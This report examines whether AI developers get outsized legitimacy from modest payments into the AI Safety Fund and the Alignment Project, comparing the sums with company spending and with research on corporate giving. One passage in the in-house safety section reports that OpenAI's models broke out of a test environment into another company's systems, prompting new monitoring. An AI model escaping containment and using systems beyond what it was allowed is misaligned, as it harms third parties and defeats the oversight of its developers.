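# Legitimacy AI developers gain from modest contributions to joint safety funds

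## The joint safety funds and the companies that pay into them

A joint safety fund pools money from several companies, foundations or governments to give grants for AI safety research outside the companies. Two such funds receive money from the largest AI developers. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) began in October 2023, when four companies and four philanthropic donors promised just over $10 million. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 and is run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with money from governments, companies and philanthropies. Its first round of grants totalled more than £27 million. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now.

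Critics think the companies get too much for this money. The journalist Tom Quinn's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* called £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into faster AI development. The sharper complaint is that a company can make a payment too small for it to notice and still appear to the public and governments as a responsible developer. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's own grant as support for ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The news site Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the Alignment Project's opening sum a meaningful addition to the field. It compared the sum with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight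 work the year before.

These positions are partly compatible, because a sum that is trivial for the company that gives it can be large for the researchers who receive it. The main disagreement is over how much credit the company should get, which depends first on how much each contributor paid.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry association behind the AISF. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the list of announcements in its *Publications*. "Frontier models" are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The FMF publishes guidance on testing these models for dangerous abilities, especially the ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses.

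The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, the category for trade associations and business leagues, rather than a charity. It states in *Our mission* that member companies' fees fund it, that their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, and that it does no lobbying. It does speak to governments in other ways. It has filed comments with US agencies on AI standards, and in June 2026 it testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives.

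Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it supports AI safety research, including independent studies and third-party evaluations, and must commit to help fund the FMF's safety work for at least three years. A company that has paid into a joint safety fund can cite that contribution as evidence of its support when it applies.

Membership dues are separate from AISF contributions, as the FMF's first public tax return (Form 990) shows. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024, and a copy is available on Siviq, a website that republishes such returns. The FMF reported $2 million in membership dues and almost no other income. It spent a little over $1 million, including $401,888 on pay and benefits, $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. It reported no donations received and no grants paid. The AISF existed for most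 of that year and began making grants in the spring, so its money cannot have gone through the FMF's accounts. Dues paid for the association's staff and lawyers, so adding them to the AISF contributions would overstate how much money reached researchers.

Each company's dues are not public, but the totals allow a guess. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025. Dividing $2 million among the four founders and $3 million among the later membership of six gives $500,000 per company in both years, which would fit a flat annual fee.

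The tax return also shows that each voting member of the association has the right to appoint one director. Most of the six directors that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) lists for 2025 come from the parts of their companies that deal with governments. Michael Sellitto is head of global affairs at Anthropic, and Owen Larter heads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Polina Zvyagina directs AI policy and governance at Meta, and Sasha Baker heads national security policy at OpenAI. Natasha Crampton is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Nicole Foster is a director at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Larter, Crampton and Baker still held those jobs in late 2026, when *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included comments from them on the forum's new scheme for rating security flaws.

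Policy staff commonly sit on trade association boards, so the list isn't evidence of anything improper. The list became more relevant to the AISF in 2025, when the FMF took over the fund.

### The AI Safety Fund

The four founders announced the AISF on 25 October 2023 in a joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Their philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later FMF pages name his organisation, Schmidt Sciences) and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Together the donors promised "over $10 million in initial funding". According to a footnote in OpenAI's version, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed its money. The FMF's own copy, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety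 Fund*, lacks the footnote.

The donors did not say how much of the $10 million came from the four companies and how much came from philanthropies. If the companies had supplied all of it, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each. Because the philanthropies paid part of the total, the companies' actual average was lower.

At first an outside body, the American non-profit Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Its advisory committee included independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience, so the companies could advise from the beginning but did not have the final say. In April 2024 Meridian described the first grants in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. Meridian had invited them to apply, with open calls to follow, and funded only research on models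 already in use.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the FMF began to manage the fund itself. The AISF had already asked for second-round proposals in late 2024. It received more than 100, and in November 2025 the FMF awarded a little over $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The FMF published the awards the next month in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, where it called the review process rigorous but did not name the reviewers.

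The takeover happened because Meridian closed, and nothing suggests that the companies sought it, but it did make the fund less independent. Until 2025 the FMF could describe the AISF as independently administered. Now the staff who manage the money answer to a board that the contributing companies appoint together with Amazon and Meta.

No company has announced a new contribution since 2023, although the joint statement on OpenAI's site included an expectation of "additional contributions from other partners". The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) current page for the fund, *AI Safety Fund*, lists the same four companies and four philanthropic donors as at the start. Amazon and Meta are not listed, although they have belonged to the FMF since 2024, and the FMF's news list, which runs into 2026, has no entry about new money. However, the FMF called the fund a $12 million initiative in its annual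 report, while other pages have "$10 million+". The difference could be a late contribution, interest, or a more exact total.

The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. Depending on which total is right, between $1 million and $3 million was left at the end of 2025, before administrative costs. The FMF plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and it has not announced a plan to refill the fund.

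### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is larger and is run by the UK government, which launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included two companies, AWS and Anthropic. The rest were public bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UK Research and Innovation, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Researchers could apply for grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million, and for computing power to run experiments. Those with a commercial product in mind could also apply for venture capital from private investors.

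The two companies' support at the launch seems to have been largely in kind. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, names AWS as the source of the computing power, and Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) put AWS's contribution at £5 million in cloud credits. Transformer named Anthropic as a second source of computing resources. This fits the current offer to grantees, which includes credits for using AI models through their developers' online interfaces. Neither the government nor AISI has said how much Anthropic gave or whether any of it was cash. It is also unclear whether the £15 million included the AWS credits. A credit is worth its face value to a researcher who would otherwise pay the list price, but it presumably costs Amazon less to provide.

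OpenAI, a leading developer, contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) in cash in February 2026, at the close of an international AI summit in India. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that new partners had brought another £12 million, raising the total to £27 million. OpenAI's share was close to half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* noted that Microsoft joined at the same time with an undisclosed amount. The other new partners were an Australian government institute and three private funders.

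OpenAI says its grant has no influence on which projects receive money. Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the three private funders, helps to administer the grant, which pays for more of the proposals already vetted through AISI's process. OpenAI's claim is believable for the first round because applications closed in September 2025 and AISI had planned to tell applicants the result by mid-November, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

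People with ties to AI companies do help guide the project, however. AISI has seven expert advisers who help set its research direction. They include Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Neither appears to have gained the seat through a company's contribution, since Kolter was an adviser at the launch, before OpenAI had paid anything, and Google is not a funder.

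The Alignment Project's second round has not happened. In February 2026, the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it was due to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later wrote in *The Alignment Project*, "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason, but it expects to run other academic grant programmes. Each company's contribution has so far paid for a single round.

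The table sets out what the six FMF members have publicly contributed to the two funds.

| Company | FMF member since | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | Not a listed donor | £5 million in AWS cloud credits |
| Anthropic | July 2023 (founder) | Donor, amount undisclosed | Backer from July 2025; computing resources, amount undisclosed |
| Google | July 2023 (founder) | Donor, amount undisclosed | Not a listed backer |
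| Meta | May 2024 | Not a listed donor | Not a listed backer |
| Microsoft | July 2023 (founder) | Donor, amount undisclosed | Backer from February 2026, amount undisclosed |
| OpenAI | July 2023 (founder) | Donor, amount undisclosed | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |

Only two of the eight company contributions in the table have a publicly known value, and only OpenAI's £5.6 million is a known sum of money. Outsiders therefore cannot credit each company in proportion to its contribution.

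### Legitimacy, credit and capabilities spending

The argument over these funds involves several terms that people often confuse, the broadest of which is legitimacy. The usual definition comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which describes it as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. For an AI developer, that means others believe that its conduct is proper and that it may be trusted to continue. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "we can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it". If people concluded from the two companies' support that they could safely go on building stronger systems, the companies would have gained legitimacy. Transformer applied the word to the research instead when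 it called the launch an endorsement of the "legitimacy" of solving the alignment problem, and a research problem can gain standing even if its funders do not.

Reputational credit is a narrower idea, the improvement in how the public, customers, staff or the press see a company because of something it did. Six new backers joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, and the UK government named two of them, OpenAI and Microsoft, in the headline of its press release, as did other outlets in theirs. Headlines like these give a company a chance to gain credit, but readers may not think better of it afterwards. Quinn named both companies in his headline but questioned their seriousness in the article.

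Policy credit is the corresponding improvement among lawmakers and officials, in the form of access, trust or lighter rules. The AISF is an early example of companies seeking it. In 2023 the companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. In the joint statement that OpenAI published that October, they called the new fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment", so contributing to it also served as evidence that they had kept a promise to a government.

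Capabilities spending is what a company spends on making its AI systems more powerful, mainly on computing power, data centres and research staff. Amazon contributes to a joint safety fund when it gives an Alignment Project grantee AWS credits to run a safety experiment, but using the same kind of servers to train a stronger model of its own counts as capabilities spending.

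## How the contributions compare with what companies spend on building AI

The four companies behind the AISF never published their individual shares, so most of the calculations have to use upper estimates. The $10 million total that the Frontier Model Forum announced is a rough upper estimate for any one company, but a very high one, since it would mean the other seven donors gave almost nothing. The average of $2.5 million per company, which assumes that the philanthropies gave nothing, is a more realistic upper estimate.

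### OpenAI's gift in minutes of spending

OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent $20.9 billion that quarter. Dina (2026) reported the revenue and loss in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, drawing on documents seen by the Wall Street Journal.

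$7.5 million ÷ $20.9 billion ≈ 0.036%

The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, and 0.036% of that is about 48 minutes. OpenAI was spending roughly $9.5 million an hour.

The result depends on which costs and which period are counted. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out certain costs, including the shares it gives to staff. These came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Adding them raises total spending to $23.5 billion, and the gift then equals 42 minutes of spending. OpenAI made the gift in February, when it was a smaller company. At the second quarter's rate of spending, with revenue of $6.7 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.1 billion, the gift equals about 58 minutes. But the gift was a single payment, and OpenAI has costs all year. At the third quarter's pace it would spend about $84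 billion in a year, and $7.5 million is 0.009% of that.

A bigger problem is that these costs include more than capabilities spending. They also cover sales, administration, safety work and the computing power used to answer users' questions. If half of the $20.9 billion went on making models more powerful, the gift would equal 0.07% of that spending. If only a tenth did, it would equal 0.36%. For the gift to reach 1%, OpenAI's capabilities spending would have to be as low as $750 million a quarter, an implausibly small share (less than 4%) of its costs.

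### The AI Safety Fund beside the cost of data centres

The contributions of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, can be compared with their capital spending, which is spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026 at about $170 billion and Alphabet's at up to $205 billion. The entire $10 million AISF would equal about 31 minutes of Microsoft's capital spending that year, or about 26 minutes of Alphabet's. If each company contributed $2.5 million, its share would equal about eight minutes of spending for Microsoft and six for Alphabet.

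Capital spending is an imperfect stand-in for capabilities spending. Both companies rent out much of their computing power to customers, and a data centre built this year will run for many years. The dates also don't match, since the companies promised the AISF money in 2023 and have built far more since. But the ratio would be small for companies of this size even if they spent much less. If Microsoft's capital spending had been a tenth of its present level, $10 million would still have been 0.06% of it.

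How large a contribution is relative to Anthropic's spending depends heavily on the date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A contribution of $2.5 million would have been about 0.6% of the 2023 figure, which is small but enough for a young company's finance team to notice. It is 0.006% of the 2026 rate. Anthropic's computing bill grew about ninetyfold while the AISF received no announced new money, so a contribution that was modest at the start became negligible.

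Some comparisons exaggerate the gap. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion. Part of that money falls due as late as the 2040s, so it is a poor comparison for a gift made in 2023. Quinn's "rounding error" comparison has a similar flaw, because the £27 million included money from governments and charities, which are not building frontier models.

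### Other denominators

Research and development (R&D) spending, unlike capital spending, includes the salaries of the people who design new models, but it also covers work on all of a company's other products. Microsoft's annual report lists R&D costs of $32.5 billion for the fiscal year to June 2025, and Alphabet's lists $49.3 billion for 2024. Both have probably risen since, so ratios based on these figures are likely to slightly overstate the companies' contributions relative to their current spending.

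Outside funding for AI safety is far smaller than what companies spend on building AI. The Alignment Project's first round was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $12 million in 2024, though that figure covers only one funder and one part of the field. OpenAI's $7.5 million is a major grant relative to these sums.

Anthropic's programme for matching its employees' donations could change the size of this pool. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for the programme, more than 250 times OpenAI's gift, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The donations could go to any kind of charity, so it is unclear how much will reach AI safety researchers. But if 2% did, that $40 million would exceed the whole first round of the Alignment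 Project. Anthropic's contributions to joint safety funds may therefore be a minor part of its outside giving.

Political spending is a useful comparison because it is another way to influence how governments treat AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is twice the announced size of the AISF and at least eight times the four companies' average contribution to it. Leading the Future, a political network that favours lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman's support was personal, so it counts as spending by an industry leader rather than by OpenAI. Both sums are early commitments for the 2026 midterm elections, not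 final totals.

The table compares the contributions with each of these amounts. The AISF shares are based on the fund's full $10 million, so they overstate what any one company gave.

| Contribution | Compared with | Amount | Contribution as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift, $7.5 million | OpenAI's adjusted costs, third quarter of 2026 | $20.9 billion | 0.036% |
| Whole AISF, $10 million | Alphabet's capital spending, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | 0.005% |
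| Whole AISF, $10 million | Microsoft's capital spending, 2026 | About $170 billion | 0.006% |
| Whole AISF, $10 million | Alphabet's R&D, 2024 | $49.3 billion | 0.02% |
| Whole AISF, $10 million | Microsoft's R&D, year to June 2025 | $32.5 billion | 0.03% |
| Whole AISF, $10 million | Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | 50% |
| OpenAI's gift, $7.5 million | Alignment Project, first round | About $36 million | 21% |
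| OpenAI's gift, $7.5 million | Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight spending, 2024 | About $12 million | 63% |

A company's contribution should be compared with its costs to judge how much it could afford to give, and with the size of the research field to judge how much the gift can do.

### Is in-house safety work the fairer measure?

A defender of the companies could object that these comparisons leave out most of what they spend on safety, which goes to their own research. OpenAI made a similar point when it announced its gift, arguing that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires the latest models and a lot of computing power. If that's right, a company that cares about safety should put most of its safety money into its own teams, and its gifts to outsiders will look small.

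The available figures support the objection as far as size goes. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D computing power in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Converting this to dollars takes some guesswork. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, put the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion for the third quarter. If R&D took between a quarter and two-thirds of this and the July week was typical, safety work would have used between about $150 million and $400 million of computing in three months, excluding salaries, and the entire AISF would pay for two to six days of that computing.

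Even that may understate the effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety teams could therefore make up a larger share of research staff than of computing spending.

OpenAI's spending on monitoring leads to a similar conclusion. In August 2026, it introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. At that rate, monitoring costs more than the Alignment Project gift once it covers more than $37.5 million of computing, about four hours of OpenAI's total spending in the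 third quarter. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Delays like these could easily cost more than any grant it has made to outside researchers.

So spending on in-house work is a better measure of how much money a company devotes to safety than its contributions to joint funds. The usual objection is that outsiders can't check or direct this spending.

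The 6% is Anthropic's estimate of its own conduct over eight days, and it is difficult to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. The company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor figures like these.

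In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which gives an idea of what such access might achieve. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was not auditing safety budgets, but a budget audit would run into the same conflict, because a detailed record of how a company uses its computing power is also a guide to its research plans.

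Better accounting could help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that each company log all its computing work and its purpose. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development and judged the basic version too easy to cheat. They argued that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when a company was trying to deceive the auditors. That might be good enough to confirm that a company had moved half its computing away from capabilities research. It would be much less useful for measuring safety spending at its present level, because an error of six percentage points would be as large as the share that Anthropic reported.

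Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen devote a separate supplement to the line between capabilities research and other research. OpenAI describes its own alignment and safety work as "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The new monitoring protects other people from OpenAI's agents, but it also lets OpenAI resume work that the company had judged too risky to continue without it. Some of this spending is more a cost of operating safely than a contribution to public knowledge.

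With or without an audit, a company chooses what its own researchers study, whether they publish, and when a project ends. The Alignment Project's grantees answer to a government institute instead. OpenAI accepts that big companies have no advantage over outsiders in many kinds of useful research, which implies that in-house spending can't fully replace spending on independent research.

The objection therefore counters the charge that the companies spend almost nothing on safety, but it does much less to justify the contributions themselves. If Anthropic's safety computing really costs hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, its share of the AISF is small even compared with its own safety budget, nearly all of which it controls.

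### Three meanings of "out of proportion"

Every contribution that can be estimated or given an upper limit is small relative to the company's means, which may be what critics mean when they call the credit out of proportion to the money. That is a fairly weak complaint, because OpenAI's gift would pay for about 12 projects at the first round's average of £450,000, and those projects are worth the same whether OpenAI spends that much in 48 minutes or in a year. The gift's small relative size matters mainly when somebody treats it as evidence of sacrifice, because giving up 0.036% of a quarter's costs shows very little about a company's priorities.

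A company's contribution can also be a small share of the joint fund, which is hard to see when announcements name all the funders alike. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's first round, so it is accurate to call it a major funder. Microsoft received similar news coverage but did not disclose how much it gave. If the £12 million from the new partners of February 2026 includes everything they gave, Microsoft and the four partners other than OpenAI contributed £6.4 million together. An equal split would put Microsoft's contribution at about £1.3 million, less than a quarter of OpenAI's.

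The AISF is a clearer case. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement credited the "over $10 million" to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the line under its title, and named the philanthropic donors only further down. If the philanthropies paid half, the average company gave $1.25 million and had its name attached to a sum eight times as large. Companies also have a reason to keep their gifts small when they would get the same credit for £1 million as for £5 million. A pledge of a fixed percentage of spending would partly address this problem.

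The remaining meaning is that a contribution costs less than other ways of earning the same credit. An AISF contribution of at most a few million dollars cost far less than Anthropic's $20 million political gift, and probably far less than OpenAI's pause in training. But these earn different kinds of credit. A political donation pleases one side and angers another, while a grant to a government research programme offends almost nobody. A pause in training, unlike a grant, is evidence that a company will accept delay when it sees a danger. Company accounts record only the spending, so to show that the funds are a bargain, a critic would also need to know how much goodwill each kind of spending produces.

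## How a contribution improves a company's reputation

A contribution earns goodwill only if people hear about it and think better of the company. The company and its partners announce the gift, journalists decide how to report it, and readers notice who else is involved and form a view of why the company paid. The public side of this process is fairly clear from the launch of the AISF in October 2023, but readers' reactions are much harder to establish. The best evidence on them comes from research on cigarette makers, oil companies and ordinary consumer brands.

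### The launch and its press coverage

On 25 October 2023 the four founding companies announced the fund and the appointment of Chris Meserole as the FMF's first executive director. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they wrote that industry had driven significant advances in AI and that "new academic research into AI safety is required". The fund was meant to meet this need by supporting independent researchers around the world, and the companies expected it to help raise safety and security standards. They gave the fund's total but did not compare it with other figures, such as their own spending or the budgets of other research funders.

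Seven of nine reports on the launch also opened with the companies' facts, without judging the sum. Reuters (2023) led with Chris Meserole and gave the fund one sentence. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, quoted the companies' prediction about standards in full. The Decoder treated the benefit as a fact in its headline, *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*.

Some outlets credited the companies with the philanthropies' money as well as their own. DailyAI's *Big Tech AI companies launch $10 million AI Safety Fund* (2023) reported that the four "have now committed $10m". Neowin's headline, *Microsoft, Google, Open AI, and Anthropic start a $10 million AI Safety...*, named only the companies. Nairametrics (2023) and McKay's *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director* also opened by presenting the fund as the companies' creation.

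Two outlets attacked the amount. Gizmodo called it "paltry" and compared it with the billions that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and the $4 billion that Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. The whole fund was 0.25% of Amazon's investment. Gizmodo concluded that the fund was a way for the companies to "keep doing what they're already doing". This criticism was partly unfair, because Gizmodo mocked $10 million as a sum for guiding the whole world on ethical AI, when the companies had promised only better tests of the most capable models.

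TechCrunch's headline, "AI titans throw a (tiny) bone to AI safety researchers" (2023; reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, 2023), was just as blunt. TechCrunch also noted that the companies had not named the fund's advisers or said how many there would be.

These nine reports aren't a random sample, and without readership figures nobody can tell which version most people saw. But the companies evidently could not count on reporters to state the sum without comparing it to something.

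### Credit from respected partners

A company that gives through a joint fund appears alongside its partners and may benefit from their reputations. With the AISF, this could happen before a partner had committed any money. TechCrunch listed the Packard Foundation as a source of initial funding but omitted the footnote's caveat that the foundation had not yet committed its money.

Meserole's appointment may have helped in a similar way. In a story that also covered the fund, DailyAI wrote that he had "solid AI credentials" from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He had earned that reputation before he joined the FMF.

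Having partners doesn't improve a fund's reputation with everyone. Gizmodo described the philanthropic donors as organisations "that also promote AI", which may have made the fund look less independent to the site's readers.

OpenAI used a different kind of association when it gave to the Alignment Project, linking its gift to the size of the whole fund. It wrote that the gift helped make the project "one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research". That description is fair, but others supplied about four-fifths of the total, and the comparison is within a small research field.

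### Whether the size of a gift matters

Some consumer research suggests that people care mainly that a company gives, and hardly at all how much. If so, calling a company's contribution "paltry" will do little harm to its reputation. INFORMS's *When firms and customers share charitable responsibility profits rise but donations fall* describes research on purchases in which part of the customer's payment goes to charity. According to the lead researcher, Jung, "Consumers feel about the same whether 1 percent or 99 percent" of the payment is donated. The researchers call this scope insensitivity (also known as scope neglect). One of them, Ayelet Gneezy, concluded that a firm makes the most profit by giving to charity but giving as little as possible.

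*Willingness to Pay for Cause-Related Marketing* (Koschate-Fischer, Stefan and Hoyer, 2012) reports four studies of how the size of a company's donation affects the price customers will pay for its product. The effect depended on customers' attitudes to donating and to the cause. It was weaker when the cause was close to the company's business, partly because of the motives customers saw behind the donation. AI safety is closely tied to an AI developer's business, so if the finding carries over, a developer would gain less from doubling its contribution to a safety fund than from doubling a gift to a hospital.

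Promising a larger donation can even make a campaign less effective. Boston College's *Framing the donation* reports that when campaigns promised to donate "at least" a certain sum, consumers were more inclined to buy if that minimum was $100,000 than if it was $10 million. The AISF's founders also announced a minimum, "over $10 million", although they were not asking anyone to buy anything.

People do seem to notice the size of a contribution when they can compare it with what the giver can afford. In some consumer experiments, participants preferred a brand that gave away a larger share of its profits over one that gave more dollars. Gizmodo's comparison with billions of dollars of investment may therefore be more damaging than the adjective it used. Companies also have a reason to announce a sum without giving a figure to compare it with.

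Specialists compare a contribution with other funding they know about. In a commentary published by UC Riverside (2025), scientists who study AI and developmental psychology accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" over its grants for research on AI and mental health. OpenAI was offering $5,000 to $100,000 per grant, while the median research project grant from the US government's mental health institute in 2024 was $642,918.

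The joint safety funds do much better in this comparison. The AISF's grants averaged about $333,000 in the first round and $473,000 in the second, and the Alignment Project's averaged about $600,000. Costs differ between fields, so the comparison is rough. But a scientist who looks at grant size has less reason to complain than a journalist who looks at the companies' budgets.

### When giving backfires

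A gift can also leave a company worse off than if it had given nothing. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) showed this in three experiments with undergraduates. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) means a company's voluntary good works.

In one experiment, 128 students read about an invented Belgian cigarette maker and rated it on a seven-point scale. All but a control group first read that the company supported either cancer charities or environmental ones, and they learned this from either its advertising or an independent monitor of corporate conduct. Another 124 students did a similar task about Exxon, with a newspaper article as the independent source. They read that Exxon had the worst environmental record in its industry, so in this case the environment was the cause connected with the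 harm the company did.

| Cause the company supported | Source of the information | Rating of cigarette maker | Rating of Exxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected with its own harm | Company advertisement | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Connected with its own harm | Independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated | Company advertisement | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated | Independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |
| No gift mentioned (control group) | None | 3.27 | 3.24 |

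Ratings rose reliably only when an independent source reported a gift to an unrelated cause. They fell below the control group's when the company itself advertised a gift to a cause connected with the harm it does. The other combinations made no reliable difference. Assuming groups of equal size, the cigarette maker's ratings rose by about 1.0 standard deviations in the first case and fell by about 0.8 in the second, which are large effects for a few sentences of text.

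An AI developer that pays for AI safety research is like a cigarette maker that supports cancer charities, because its own products contribute to the problem. On this evidence, the joint statement of October 2023 could have hurt the four companies' reputations among readers who already thought badly of them, and neutral news reports would have had no effect.

The comparison with tobacco is harsh, though. Yoon and colleagues point to earlier studies in which companies with good or neutral reputations often gained more from supporting causes close to their business. A calculator maker, for example, did better by supporting fair manufacturing overseas than by supporting women's and minority rights. Whether contributing to a safety fund helps or hurts an AI developer's reputation may therefore depend on what people already thought of the company.

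The students assumed that the companies wanted good publicity, rating that motive at about 6.6 out of 7 whatever the cause and source. Their belief that the company also cared about the cause varied much more. For the cigarette maker, it averaged 2.22 when they learned of the gift from an advertisement and 3.27 when they learned of it from the independent monitor. This belief accounted for roughly a third of the source's effect on ratings. So a critic who points out that AI companies want good press is probably telling people what they already assume. Evidence that a company doesn't care about safety would hurt its reputation more.

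The remaining experiment, with 139 students, varied how much a company gave to a cancer cause and how much it spent advertising the gift. All the students who heard about a gift learned of it from the company's own advertising. When the cigarette maker gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on publicity, students rated it 4.17, compared with 3.27 in the control group. When the researchers swapped the two amounts, the rating was 1.63. A maker of nicotine patches, which already had a good reputation, was rated 5.65 in the control group, 6.30 when it gave more than it spent on publicity, and 4.21 when the amounts were swapped.

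The AISF does well by this measure, because the FMF's advertising of all kinds in its first year cost less than 2% of the fund's announced size. But readers of the launch coverage didn't have that figure. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the gift's size, because the company with the better ratio gave almost nine times as much. Students who read about the larger gift saw a table that ranked the company fourth among 30 donors, while the table in the other version ranked it 28th. They may have been rewarding the size of the gift rather than the ratio, which would fit the idea that people notice size when they can compare it with something.

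### Goodwill as insurance

Goodwill may be worth most to a company after something goes wrong. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, summarised the theory as "good deeds earn chits". A company's giving builds what he calls moral capital among communities and others who deal with it. If the company later causes harm, these people are more willing to give it the benefit of the doubt, and they punish it less.

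Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested this with an event study, which looks for unusual movements in a company's share price around the date of some news. They examined 178 legal or regulatory actions against firms from 1993 to 2003. Firms whose good works were for society at large had some protection when the bad news came, while good works for a firm's trading partners gave none. Contributing to a joint safety fund is the protective type, since the fund's grants go to outside researchers and not to customers or suppliers.

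Firms that do good works may also be better run, which could itself steady their share prices. Julian, Gao and Jia (2021), in *Do Firms Use Corporate Social Responsibility To Insure Against Stock Price Risk?*, partly addressed this problem using a rule change by the US financial regulator. The change exposed a randomly chosen group of firms to more short selling, in which investors bet that a share will fall. Those firms increased their CSR more than other firms, and investors then bet against them less. This is good evidence that managers use CSR deliberately for this protection.

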